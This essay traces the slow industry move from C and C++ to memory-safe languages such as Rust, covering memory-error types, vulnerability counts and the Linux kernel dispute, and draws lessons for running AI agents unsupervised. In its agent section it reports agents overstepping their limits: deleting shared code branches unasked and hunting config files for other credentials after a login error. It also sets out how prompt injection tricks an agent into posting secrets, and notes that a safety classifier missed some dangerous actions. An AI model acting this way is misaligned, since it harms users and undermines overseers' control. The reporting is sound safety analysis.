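# What the slow shift to memory-safe software suggests about running AI agents unsupervised

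## What memory safety is and what it means to run an agent unsupervised

Memory safety means that a program can read or write only memory it is entitled to use, and only while that memory is valid. C and C++, which most operating systems, browsers and network servers are written in, do not enforce it. They leave the checking to the programmer, and an ordinary mistake, such as miscounting the items in a list, can let an attacker read the program's secrets or take control of the machine. Over the past decade, software companies and governments have slowly moved towards languages that prevent such mistakes. More recently, the software industry has begun to release AI agents, in which a language model runs commands and edits files to complete a task. Many people run these agents unsupervised, meaning that they do not approve each step. In both cases people accepted a known risk because avoiding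 it took time and effort. Memory safety has a long record, which may help in judging unsupervised agents.

### Two kinds of memory error

A running program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory and finds a piece of data through a pointer, a value that holds a cell's number. *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering*, by the security engineer Alex Gaynor, gives the example of an application that stores to-do lists for many users. Suppose the program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list. In C, unless the programmer wrote code to check the item number against the list's length, the program works out where an eleventh item would be and reads whatever is there, which may be the first item of another user's list. This is a type of spatial error called an out-of-bounds read. If the program instead changes the eleventh item, it makes an out-of-bounds write and could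 alter the other user's list.

A temporal error occurs when a program accesses the right memory location at the wrong time. For example, a user deletes a list, and the program releases the memory for other uses but keeps the old pointer. When the program later follows that pointer to fetch the first item, the memory may hold another user's list. Programmers call this a use-after-free. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) adds another category, reading memory that a program has declared but never filled, but according to Gaynor, out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-frees account for most of the vulnerabilities.

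### From a bug to an attack

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) models every attack of this kind as beginning with the same two steps: a pointer becomes invalid, and the program uses it anyway. What the attacker gains depends on whether the program reads or writes through that pointer.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, shows the harm an attacker can do just by reading memory. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer then sent the message back. The flawed versions didn't check the stated length against what had arrived. *The Heartbleed Bug*, by the security vendor Invicti, describes how an attacker could send a few bytes, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive those bytes followed by whatever was next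 to them in the server's memory. The US government alert *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, from US-CERT, warned that attackers could repeat the request as often as they needed and might collect passwords and secret keys. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare had doubted that anyone could extract a server's private key this way, and publicly challenged people to try. Two people succeeded roughly nine hours later, one with 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000.

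Writing past the end of reserved memory can give an attacker control of the program. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the address to return to, and in C that address often sits close to the function's own variables. Suppose the function reserves room for 100 characters of input and does not check the length. If an attacker sends 120, the extra characters overwrite the return address, and when the function ends, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose. In the oldest version of the attack, that address held machine code the attacker had sent in the same input.

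A use-after-free can also let an attacker choose what code the program runs. *PTAuth* (2020) explains that the attacker gets the program to store a crafted object in the freed memory before the program next uses it. The program still treats that memory as the old object. If the old object held the address of a function to call, the program now takes that address from the attacker's data.

Chip and operating-system makers responded with mitigations, which make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. One marks regions of memory as data that the processor must never execute. Attackers then strung together fragments of the program's existing code instead of sending their own. Another mitigation shuffles the program's memory layout at each start so that attackers do not know which address to write, but an out-of-bounds read can reveal the address. An attacker may not need to run code at all.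 Szekeres and colleagues give the example of an overflow that changes a variable called isAdmin from false to true. The later survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, notes that researchers needed more than a decade to show that shuffling alone does not stop attacks that reuse existing code. During that time, people relied on shuffling without knowing how far it fell short.

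### How memory-safe languages work, and what they cost

A memory-safe language prevents memory errors rather than blocking the exploits that use them. Engineers call this prevention by construction, which means designing a system so that a whole class of error cannot occur and nobody has to catch each instance.

The eleventh-item error is the simpler one to stop. The language stores each list's length with the list and checks every item number against it while the program runs. A bad number causes an error or a crash. Gaynor admits this may seem severe but prefers it to letting users steal each other's data. The program runs slower because it repeats the check on every access that might go wrong. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) calls this overhead considerable, but adds that a careful C programmer who writes the checks by hand can slow a program about as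 much.

Languages such as Java and Go handle the deleted list with a garbage collector, a component that frees memory only once the program can no longer reach it. The list therefore stays in place as long as a usable pointer to it exists. The collector uses processor time and memory, and it can interrupt the program at unpredictable moments. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, describes the effect as negligible on modern hardware but still a concern for small embedded devices and systems that must respond in real time.

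Rust does not use a garbage collector. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, gives each piece of data one owner and frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed reference could outlive the data, or in which one part could change the data while another is still reading it. The compiler therefore catches a use-after-free before the program runs. Rust still checks most item numbers while the program runs, as Java does. Following the compiler's rules takes programmers time, and the NSA warns that in the strictest languages it can take considerable work just to get a program to compile. Any change of language also means retraining staff and keeping the old code in use for years.

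These protections have gaps. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as unsafe, which they need to do to deal directly with the operating system, for instance. Inside the block, the programmer rather than the compiler must guarantee some of the safety rules, but the marks do show where to inspect. Programs in safe languages also call older libraries in C, and mixing languages can make a program less secure. Jacobs and colleagues cite a finding by Mergendahl and colleagues that rewriting parts of a hardened C or C++ program in Rust could reopen an attack that the hardening had closed, because the remaining C or C++ code could overwrite a code address belonging to the Rust part.

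As Gaynor puts it, programmers have to do extra work to avoid these bugs in C, whereas in a memory-safe language they have to go out of their way to create one. The memory-safe language therefore provides a safe default, a protection that stays on unless someone deliberately turns it off.

### What a CVE is

Much of the evidence about memory errors consists of counts of CVEs, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has a unique identifier containing a year and a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, so that people in different organisations know they mean the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, an entry starts when somebody discovers a flaw. An authorised organisation, often the maker of the software, then assigns the identifier and writes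 a short description with references, and the programme publishes the record.

By this measure, memory errors account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. But a CVE records a flaw that someone found and reported, so the totals also depend on how hard people look. In 2026 they rose too sharply for carelessness among programmers to explain. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before people began using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to search for bugs. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

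### What an agent does, and who checks it

An AI agent is a model that works on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop" (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The model receives the request and descriptions of the tools it may use. It then produces text that names a tool, such as email search, and the tool's inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call, and the loop continues until the task is done. A coding agent's tools include a command line, so a single call can delete a directory or publish a private file.

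How much of this a person sees varies widely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers most of the possible arrangements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log that helps to tell them apart. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

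When the user approves actions one by one, which Claude Code calls manual mode, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt before most steps that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user would have seen the delete command and could have refused it, provided they read the prompt. People who answer prompts all day tend not to read them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Its users accept 93 percent of prompts.

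A user can also approve a plan before the agent edits anything. The agent explores the project and writes down what it intends to do, then waits for the user to agree. This focuses the user's attention on decisions, but a plan might include "delete stale branches" without specifying which ones. After agreeing, the user can let the agent carry on without further prompts.

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions before they run, instead of the person. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's explanations nor text from a hostile web page can influence its decision. Anthropic says the classifier would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. When Anthropic introduced the mode, the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted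 in real sessions. That sample is small, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission modes control whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can touch once it runs. A sandbox without network access would have kept the delete command from reaching the shared server, but it would also have kept the agent from doing any legitimate work there. This is why people who use sandboxes keep having to make exceptions to their restrictions.

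The last arrangement is bypass mode, which has no permission prompts and no automated check in their place. Claude Code still stops for a few actions, but it would have gone ahead with the branch deletion.

Unsupervised deployment means running an agent without a person approving its individual actions. This includes bypass mode, auto mode, and an agent working freely inside a sandbox. These setups differ enormously in risk, and arguments about "letting agents run" often go wrong because one side is thinking of bypass mode and the other of a locked-down sandbox.

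### Overreach and prompt injection

The branch deletion is a case of overreach, where the agent pursues the task it was given but takes a step the user did not authorise. In another case from the same log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Such cases are hard to catch because the agent is not hostile and each step looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic distinguishes overreach from honest mistakes, in which the agent has its facts wrong, for example by believing that a shared resource is a test copy.

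Prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a web page, file or tool result to get an agent to treat that text as instructions. For example, an agent might open a file containing an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and do so. The model receives the user's request and the file's contents as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. A rule against following anything found in a file would not work because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent has to let a tool's documentation change its behaviour to learn how to use the tool. They contrast this with the processor's mark for data it must never execute, which works every time. Training a model to ignore hostile text works only some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

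### The question

Bob Lord writes in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, published by CISA, that software engineers have known for over half a century that attackers could exploit memory errors. In 1988 the Morris worm used a buffer overflow, a kind of out-of-bounds write, and caused a major internet outage. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues still called it unrealistic to rewrite vulnerable programs in safer languages, given the billions of lines of C and C++ in use and the need for speed. Most of the defences researchers had proposed for existing code went unused, often because they slowed programs down or broke them.

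Lord explains the delay by saying that until a few years ago no language combined the speed of C with built-in memory safety. Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015. The lack of a suitable language must be part of the answer, but in 2023 Lord's own agency was still urging companies to make a plan, so something else had to move the industry too. If the language mattered most, agents are in a poor position, because Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on a probabilistic model may be impossible. If published counts, changed defaults or pressure from customers and governments mattered more, some of the same causes may already be acting on the companies that build and run agents.

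## How counting vulnerabilities made the problem hard to deny

Engineers who wanted the industry to leave C and C++ could always point to disasters such as the Morris worm and Heartbleed, but a single disaster is easy to blame on one careless programmer. Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and a few outsiders published counts of vulnerabilities sorted by cause, often covering hundreds at a time. Memory errors usually accounted for near 70 percent of them.

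### Where the 70 percent came from

In a July 2019 blog post, Microsoft (2019) wrote that memory errors were the root cause of about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed and assigned a CVE. Its engineers had presented the figure at a security conference that February. The count covered Microsoft's own products and was not limited to severe flaws. Slides from Microsoft (2020) show the same share for patches from 2006 to 2019, so one bad year does not explain it.

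Google's Chrome team found the same proportion in a narrower set of bugs. *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes an analysis of 912 high or critical severity bugs in the browser's stable version since 2015. About 70 percent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-frees.

The often-quoted figure of 73.9 percent for Firefox covers only the component that applies a page's styling rules. Mozilla had rewritten this component in Rust to make it faster, and then asked which of its old bugs Rust would have prevented. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019) lists 69 security bugs since 2002 and concludes that 51 of them could not have occurred in Rust. Of the 34 that Mozilla rated high or critical, 32 involved memory. For Firefox as a whole, *Quantifying Memory Unsafety and Reactions to It* (Gaynor, 2021)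 attributes 72 percent of the vulnerabilities in 2019 to memory unsafety.

Among whole products, Android had the highest share. Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019), who worked on Android at Google, attributed 90 percent of its high-severity vulnerabilities in 2018 to use-after-frees, out-of-bounds accesses and integer overflows. An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. It often leads to a memory error, for instance when the program uses the wrong number as a length, but it is not one itself.

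Fish in a Barrel, a group outside Apple that includes Gaynor, classified every CVE in the security notes that Apple publishes with each update. Its *Memory Unsafety in Apple's Operating Systems* (2019) found that 173 of the 261 vulnerabilities in iOS 12 (66.3 percent) and 213 of the 298 in macOS 10.14 (71.5 percent) were memory errors.

Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tracks zero-days across all companies' products. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reported 58 for that year, of which 39, or 67 percent, were memory errors.

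### Why the counts persuaded people

Memory-safety bugs remained about 70 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities despite intensive code review, training and tools that search source code for mistakes. A sceptic could say that a better programmer would have prevented Heartbleed by remembering to check a length. It is much harder to explain hundreds of bugs that way at a company that was already trying to prevent them.

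The companies also had different programmers, products and review procedures. If Microsoft alone had reported such a share, its rivals could have blamed its habits. But these products all contained a large amount of C and C++.

Apart from Apple's, the product figures came from the companies themselves, which could see details of each bug that outsiders could not. They had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes. Microsoft's 2020 slides, presented by Matt Miller, even included a memory error that Miller had personally added to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. But the companies also had a stake in the findings. Chromium's page uses its figure to justify the project's next round of work, and Rust began with an engineer at Mozilla.

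Gaynor's slides use the shares to counter the claim that unsafe languages do not lead to more vulnerabilities, but shares alone can't settle that. If a company could remove 70 of its 100 vulnerabilities by changing language, it would have 30 left only if the new code had no more bugs of other kinds than the old code. Mozilla's rewrite did introduce such a bug, because the engineers overlooked a check in the old C++ code and so brought back a flaw that exposed users' browsing history. Settling the question required comparing vulnerability rates in safe and unsafe code from the same product, as Google later did for Android.

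The shares were still much of what persuaded people. Lord made the US government's case in 2023 by listing the Microsoft, Chrome, Mozilla and Project Zero figures, and quoted Mozilla's 32 out of 34 without mentioning that it covered a single component. Others stretched the numbers further. Slashdot's headline, *Chrome: 70% of All Security Bugs Are Memory Safety Issues*, left out the restriction to severe bugs. Internet Society's *How to Talk to Your Manager About Memory Safety* attributes "between 60 and 90 percent of all software flaws" in unsafe languages to memory errors, although most software flaws have nothing to do with security.

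### What a share leaves out

The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can fall even when the number of memory errors stays the same. Suppose a company fixes 100 vulnerabilities in a year, 70 of them memory errors. The next year it hires people to look for faulty permission checks, and they find 75 additional flaws. If the company fixes those along with 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws, as before, memory errors make up 70 of 175 fixes, or 40 percent.

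A share can also hide progress. If the company had instead halved its memory errors and changed nothing else, they would make up 35 of 65, or 54 percent. Anyone following only the share would think the first company had done better, so the number of memory errors has to be reported as well. On Android that number fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google (2022).

The result also depends on how people sort the bugs. TechRadar's *Google reveals more on how it's upping Android security* reports Google's figure for Android in 2019 as 59 percent of high and critical vulnerabilities. Google later gave 76 percent for the same year and severities. The most likely explanation is that Google had changed its categories, and the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone measuring progress from 2019. Fish in Barrel's *2021 in Memory Unsafety* (2021) also found variation across four releases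 each of Apple's iOS and macOS, with shares from 59 to 66 percent for iOS and from 53 to 72 percent for macOS. The 71.5 percent that Gaynor and Microsoft both cited was the highest of the eight figures.

Counts restricted to severe bugs can also leave out memory errors that remain in the code. In 2019 Google moved the Android code that decodes audio and video, a frequent source of vulnerabilities, into a tighter sandbox. This made users safer without fixing the bugs, which Vander Stoep and Zhang note would now receive a lower severity rating.

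Vulnerability counts also depend on where researchers look. Google's *Data Driven Security Hardening in Android* (2021) calls vulnerability reports "inherently biased" because researchers concentrate on areas where others have already found bugs and on those where good tools exist. One such tool, the fuzzer, feeds a program random input and watches for crashes. Memory errors often cause crashes, whereas a program that shows a file to the wrong user may keep running normally. Researchers at different companies use similar tools, which may explain some of the agreement between the companies' figures.

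I think the zero-days are the best answer to this worry, since attackers choose bugs that work rather than bugs that a fuzzer finds easily. But the record is incomplete because, as Stone stresses, it contains only exploits that somebody detected and disclosed. A year later, *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) raised the 2021 total from 58 to 69. Depending on what the 11 additions were, the share of memory bugs that year could be anywhere from 57 to 72 percent.

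Memory errors also appear to do more harm than their share of vulnerabilities suggests. In 2022, they made up 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins but 86 percent of the critical ones. Google explains that a faulty permission check usually exposes one resource, while a memory error can give an attacker everything the program has access to. Severity ratings are partly guesses about what an attacker could do, but Google also found that memory errors accounted for 78 percent of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited over the previous few years.

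Still, the 70 percent figure does not mean that memory errors cause 70 percent of security breaches. According to Microsoft's 2020 slides, most vulnerabilities were not known to have been exploited, and many attackers had turned to easier methods, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords.

Old figures also stay in circulation. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, which Google last updated in July 2025, still attributed over 60 percent of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google put the share of new vulnerabilities caused by memory errors below 20 percent.

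### What AI bug finding did to the counts

AI models helped drive the 2026 surge in CVEs by making vulnerabilities far easier to find. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* counted 15,074 new entries in the US government's database in September, against 4,537 a year earlier. By 25 October, the year's count was 1.8 times the total for all of 2025. DefectDojo sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from alarm, but it took its counts from public data. It acknowledges that part of the rise came from organisations clearing backlogs.

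Chrome is the clearest example. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that one update to the browser fixed 433 vulnerabilities, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google itself reported 401 of them, and Chrome's director of engineering credited better AI models and more investment in using them. Most of these bugs had presumably been there for some time, so the higher count doesn't mean Chrome had become that much more dangerous.

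Sources differ on whether attacks rose as well. Claims Journal found no increase by late July in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Two months later, Google's threat researchers had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported for The Record. The monthly rate had risen by about two thirds, which the researchers attributed to attackers turning known, high-risk flaws into working attacks faster, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

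Jack Cable, a former adviser at CISA, argues in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (2026) that nearly all the vulnerabilities AI models have found so far belong to classes engineers have known about for years. He notes that buffer overflows still rank second on a list of the classes attackers exploit most. The proportion of each class may be changing, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the types of vulnerability people discover.

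This makes the old shares hard to extend. If AI models are better than fuzzers at finding faulty permission checks, the memory share will fall even if nobody fixes any more memory errors. If companies use the models mainly to search old C code, the share could rise while new code becomes safer. Android's figure of under 20 percent dates from before the 2026 surge, so AI bug finding on that scale does not explain it. A share calculated from the 2026 data would need much more careful interpretation.

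### What made counting possible

The counts relied on a public catalogue, a shared way of classifying bugs and a habit of disclosing them. Anyone who wants to count the failures of AI agents will need something similar.

The catalogue's identifiers prevent double counting. Apple's iOS and macOS share a lot of code, and Fish in a Barrel warns that many of the same CVEs appear in the notes for both. Adding the two totals would therefore overstate the number of flaws. Without common identifiers, an outsider would struggle to notice the overlap.

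A shared classification lets people compare one company's bugs with another's, because engineers at Microsoft and Google mean the same thing by a use-after-free. But some published descriptions are too vague to classify. Apple described many flaws in its image-handling code only as "addressed with improved checks", which could refer to almost any kind of bug. Fish in a Barrel generally left such cases out of its count of memory-safety bugs, even where a memory error seemed likely, so its figures are probably somewhat low.

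Disclosure was the hardest of the three to establish, and it remains incomplete. Apple typically does not document security bugs it finds and fixes internally. It did not start marking flaws that attackers might already be exploiting until November 2020, and Android followed in January 2021. Stone estimates that without those labels, the public would probably never have heard of 12 of the 58 zero-days listed for 2021.

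Disclosure can also make security look worse. The number of known zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. A company that starts reporting honestly may therefore look less secure than a competitor that keeps quiet.

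## Developer pride and the dispute over Rust in the Linux kernel

Some professional C and C++ programmers remained unconvinced by the counts. Fish in a Barrel had also been studying which arguments got programmers to reconsider. At the Enigma security conference in February 2021, Gaynor sorted programmers' reactions into the five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The stages were partly a joke, but Linux developers then spent nearly five years arguing over several of the claims in the talk.

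### Five reactions to the evidence

Denial is the claim that unsafe languages do not lead to more vulnerabilities. Gaynor answered it with the companies' figures and one for Linux. Memory errors accounted for 65 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities in six months of security notices from Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

An angry programmer admits that C code can have bugs but adds that "if you were a better programmer, you wouldn't have this problem". Gaynor answered by pointing to *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents, which came out of work on patient safety.

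In the bargaining stage, programmers accept the problem and hope to handle it with fuzzers, sandboxes and mitigations. Gaynor replied that the companies with all those memory errors already did this. Google ran fuzzers for Chrome on tens of thousands of processor cores, Apple sandboxed every iPhone app, and the industry had paid millions of dollars to people who reported bugs. In the essay for engineering executives, Gaynor grants that such measures lower the risk and urges anyone who stays with C++ to adopt them, but calls them "woefully insufficient". At the 2019 Pwn2Own hacking contest, all but one of the successful attacks used at least one memory error, so the measures had left plenty of bugs to exploit. The contest results don't show how many attacks the measures had prevented.

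Depression sets in when programmers consider the trillion lines of C and C++ in existence and decide that nobody can rewrite them. Gaynor advised starting with code that runs with high privileges, enforces a security guarantee or is easy for attackers to reach. The slides listed Firefox, the image library librsvg, a group of Python cryptography projects and Rust for Linux as proof that gradual migration works. Including Rust for Linux was premature, since in February 2021 the official kernel did not yet contain any Rust.

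People who reach acceptance stop asking whether to change languages and start asking how. This scheme is flawed because it treats every objection as a feeling to get over. Someone who says that a migration costs too much may be right, and Gaynor concedes in the essay that a company would have to hire for different skills, retrain its staff and rewrite a lot of code.

### The belief in better programmers

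*How Complex Systems Fail* argues against attributing an accident to the last mistake before it. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike. If the hospital dismisses the nurse but leaves the bottles as they are, the next nurse may confuse them too.

The same reasoning applies to C. If a program has a million places where a mistake could corrupt memory, and its programmers get 9,999 out of every 10,000 right, they leave 100 errors. Programmers ten times as careful would still leave 10, and an attacker may need only one. The angry programmer is right that skill matters, but no realistic amount of it would eliminate these errors from a program the size of a browser or a kernel.

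The belief still appeared in print in 2025, when Hackaday's *TrapC*, by a long-time C and C++ programmer, called memory safety a red herring. It argued that nearly all the worst vulnerabilities come from programs that fail to check their input, and that the remedy includes "preventing lazy or inattentive programmers from introducing the next world-famous CVE". Heartbleed weakens this argument because, although it began with unchecked input, a memory-safe language would have turned the same mistake into an error or a crash.

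The belief may last partly because C programmers seldom get prompt evidence against it. In 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, gave a talk about bugs in its C code. According to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, one was a 15-year-old flaw in the Bluetooth code, which used a pointer without checking it first, so the programmer who wrote it could have believed for 15 years that it was correct.

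Some people also see C as part of their identity. In LWN's *Comments on "Rust-for-Linux developer Wedson Almeida Filho drops out"* (2025), one reader wanted any successor to C to keep its "simplicity and spirit of empowerment". Another replied that C's simplicity does not exist. It is flattering to use a language that relies entirely on the programmer to avoid mistakes, and it can feel like an accusation when a compiler rejects your code. But relying on the programmer makes safety depend on a person paying attention every time, as a permission prompt does.

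### The reasons developers give

Developers who discuss Rust with researchers mostly raise practical concerns. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports on a meeting where practitioners discussed the security of government software supply chains. Some wanted to move to Rust but had no reliable tool for translating their old code, and translating it by hand was often too expensive. They also worried that Rust's steep learning curve would make it harder to recruit and train people. The performance trade-offs deterred some of them, and a few from the space industry said that Rust produced more errors than C or C++ under high radiation.

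None of these reasons is pride, but people rarely admit to their peers that they are too proud to learn something. Interview studies can also miss the people who refuse to learn Rust. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) recruited its interviewees through Rust forums and chat channels. That suits a study of how Rust programmers use unsafe code, but the interviews provide little evidence about C programmers who never joined those forums.

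An experiment with students gives some idea of how hard Rust is to learn. In *Translating C To Rust* (2024), undergraduates at the National University of Singapore received an introduction to Rust and had 20 days to translate one of eight real C programs for a course grade. All 31 of the final translations that the researchers could use were entirely in safe Rust. That suggests Rust takes weeks rather than years to learn. However, only 33 of the 73 students let the researchers use their work, and those who struggled may have been less willing. The students also had no career in C to protect, and nobody would depend on their code for the next decade.

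### From proposal to merge

The Linux kernel runs Android phones, most web servers and a lot of industrial equipment. Its developers wrote it almost entirely in C. Each part has one or more maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, combines their work into each release.

Torvalds had always refused C++, according to Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, so a second language was far from certain to be accepted. At the Linux Security Summit in 2019, Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas said that memory errors caused about two thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities. They had a project for using Rust to write kernel modules, pieces of code that the kernel loads when needed. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* dates the effort to bring Rust into the kernel from that talk.

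Over the next three years a group called Rust for Linux, led by Miguel Ojeda, built what such modules would need. Torvalds merged the result into version 6.1 in 2022, with a list of 173 people to thank. The merge was a trial to find out whether Rust was worth its costs "technically, procedurally and socially", as Ojeda (2025), in *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*, later put it. The documentation warned users that the kernel did not yet contain any Rust drivers fit for production. (A driver is the code that operates a device, such as a graphics card.)

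Up to this point, Rust had affected the C maintainers very little. They could ignore it, and if the trial failed, Torvalds could remove it.

### The disputes of 2024 and 2025

A Rust driver has to call the kernel's C functions to do anything useful. Developers on the Rust for Linux project therefore write wrappers that express the rules for using a C function in a form the Rust compiler can check. For example, if a driver must hold a certain lock when it calls a function, the compiler can reject a driver that calls the function without holding that lock.

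Wedson Almeida Filho, a Microsoft engineer, presented wrappers of this kind for filesystems at a developers' meeting in May 2024. Ted Ts'o, who maintains the widely used ext4 filesystem, objected that C developers would keep changing the underlying functions and would not repair the Rust wrappers each time. Ts'o said nobody was going to force them all to learn Rust. Almeida Filho left the project that August after almost four years. Neowin's *Rust for Linux team suffers blow as its leader steps down* reports that he no longer had the energy to deal with "nontechnical nonsense".

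Ts'o's objection had a technical basis, however. Kernel developers do not promise to keep internal functions the same, and they change them often. Whoever changes a function is expected to fix all the code that calls it. If some of that code is in Rust, a C developer must either learn enough Rust to fix it or wait for someone else to, and maintainers who took on a C filesystem 20 years ago did not agree to do either.

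Advocates of Rust sometimes answer that maintainers need not learn the language. *Assessing Progress on Memory Safety at USENIX Enigma Conference*, from Prossimo, a project that funds memory-safe software, points out that the rest of a program can use many Rust modules as if they were written in C. This works well for a library with a fixed set of functions, since C programmers can call it without reading its Rust code. In the kernel, however, the Rust code calls the C code and breaks when that C code changes.

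The conflict peaked in early 2025. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, rejected a patch that would have let Rust drivers use that code through a wrapper. The wrapper would have sat outside Hellwig's part of the kernel, and the Rust developers offered to maintain it. Hellwig still objected, saying that a two-language code base would be a pain to maintain and that anyone who wanted Rust should handle the mismatch in their own driver.

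Linux Magazine reports that Torvalds responded with a rule that maintainers did not have to accept Rust patches themselves, but had no say over Rust code elsewhere that merely used their functions. Hellwig could therefore ignore the wrapper but not block it. Soon afterwards, he stepped down as maintainer of the code it wrapped.

The rule assigned the extra work of supporting a second language to the people who wanted it, but did not eliminate that work. Corbet (2025), in LWN's *Weekly Edition for December 18, 2025*, reports Ojeda saying that he had to test the combined code for the next release every day to find changes that broke the Rust build. In his slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Rust for Linux* (2025), Ojeda counted about 30 maintainers and reviewers but only about seven active members of the core team. Hellwig had reason to doubt a promise that the Rust developers would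 maintain the wrappers indefinitely, because Almeida Filho, one of the most productive of those developers, had left six months earlier.

### The end of the experiment

At the Kernel Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025, Ojeda asked whether Rust was still an experiment. According to Corbet, Ojeda told the other maintainers that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year. Millions of phones running Android 16 already included a memory-sharing module written in Rust. Kroah-Hartman said that Rust drivers were proving far safer than C ones and had caused fewer problems with the rest of the kernel than he had feared. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, expected the graphics developers to stop accepting new C drivers in about a year. Torvalds agreed that it was time to drop the experimental label, and Ojeda wrote the patch that removed it.

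There was still little evidence of how safe Rust code was in the kernel. At the summit, Kroah-Hartman noted that none of it had yet received a CVE. The first came within days, for a flaw that could crash the system but, in his view, would not let an attacker exploit the corrupted memory. In LWN's *Quotes of the week* (2025), he compared it with the 159 CVEs issued for the kernel's C code on the same day. The kernel contains vastly more C than Rust, and much of the C is old, so these counts alone don't show how much safer Rust is.

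The complaint about immature tools was harder to answer. Most people who build Linux use GCC, a family of compilers that supports a very wide range of processors; Rust's own compiler supports fewer. Arnd Bergmann, another maintainer at the summit, agreed to end the experiment but said that Rust still "doesn't work on architectures that nobody uses". A version of GCC that handles Rust could by then read the kernel's Rust code but could not yet turn all of it into a working program. DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025) adds that Rust still lacked a finished formal specification, which would give developers of a second compiler a definitive text to work from.

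Some of this remained true in 2026. The Rust Project's *Rust for Linux* page explains that the kernel relies on Rust features that the language's designers have not yet declared stable and that may still change. In November the Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) reported "huge progress" because the Rust Project had gone from one goal for Linux to thirteen in two years. Most were under way, but each is also something that kernel developers want and do not fully have. Ojeda (2026), in a patch series on Rust versions, tied the kernel's minimum Rust compiler version to the one in Debian's stable release, so developers would not have to keep up with the newest version.

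Developers keep submitting new Rust code, mostly at the edges of the kernel. *Rust-Powered RAM Disks Move Closer to the Linux Kernel* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a driver, proposed in November, that makes part of a computer's memory behave like a disk. The existing C driver allows a program to read a block of memory while another is writing to it, which can produce a mixture of old and new data. The Rust version makes them take turns, which is somewhat slower. Torvalds has not merged it yet.

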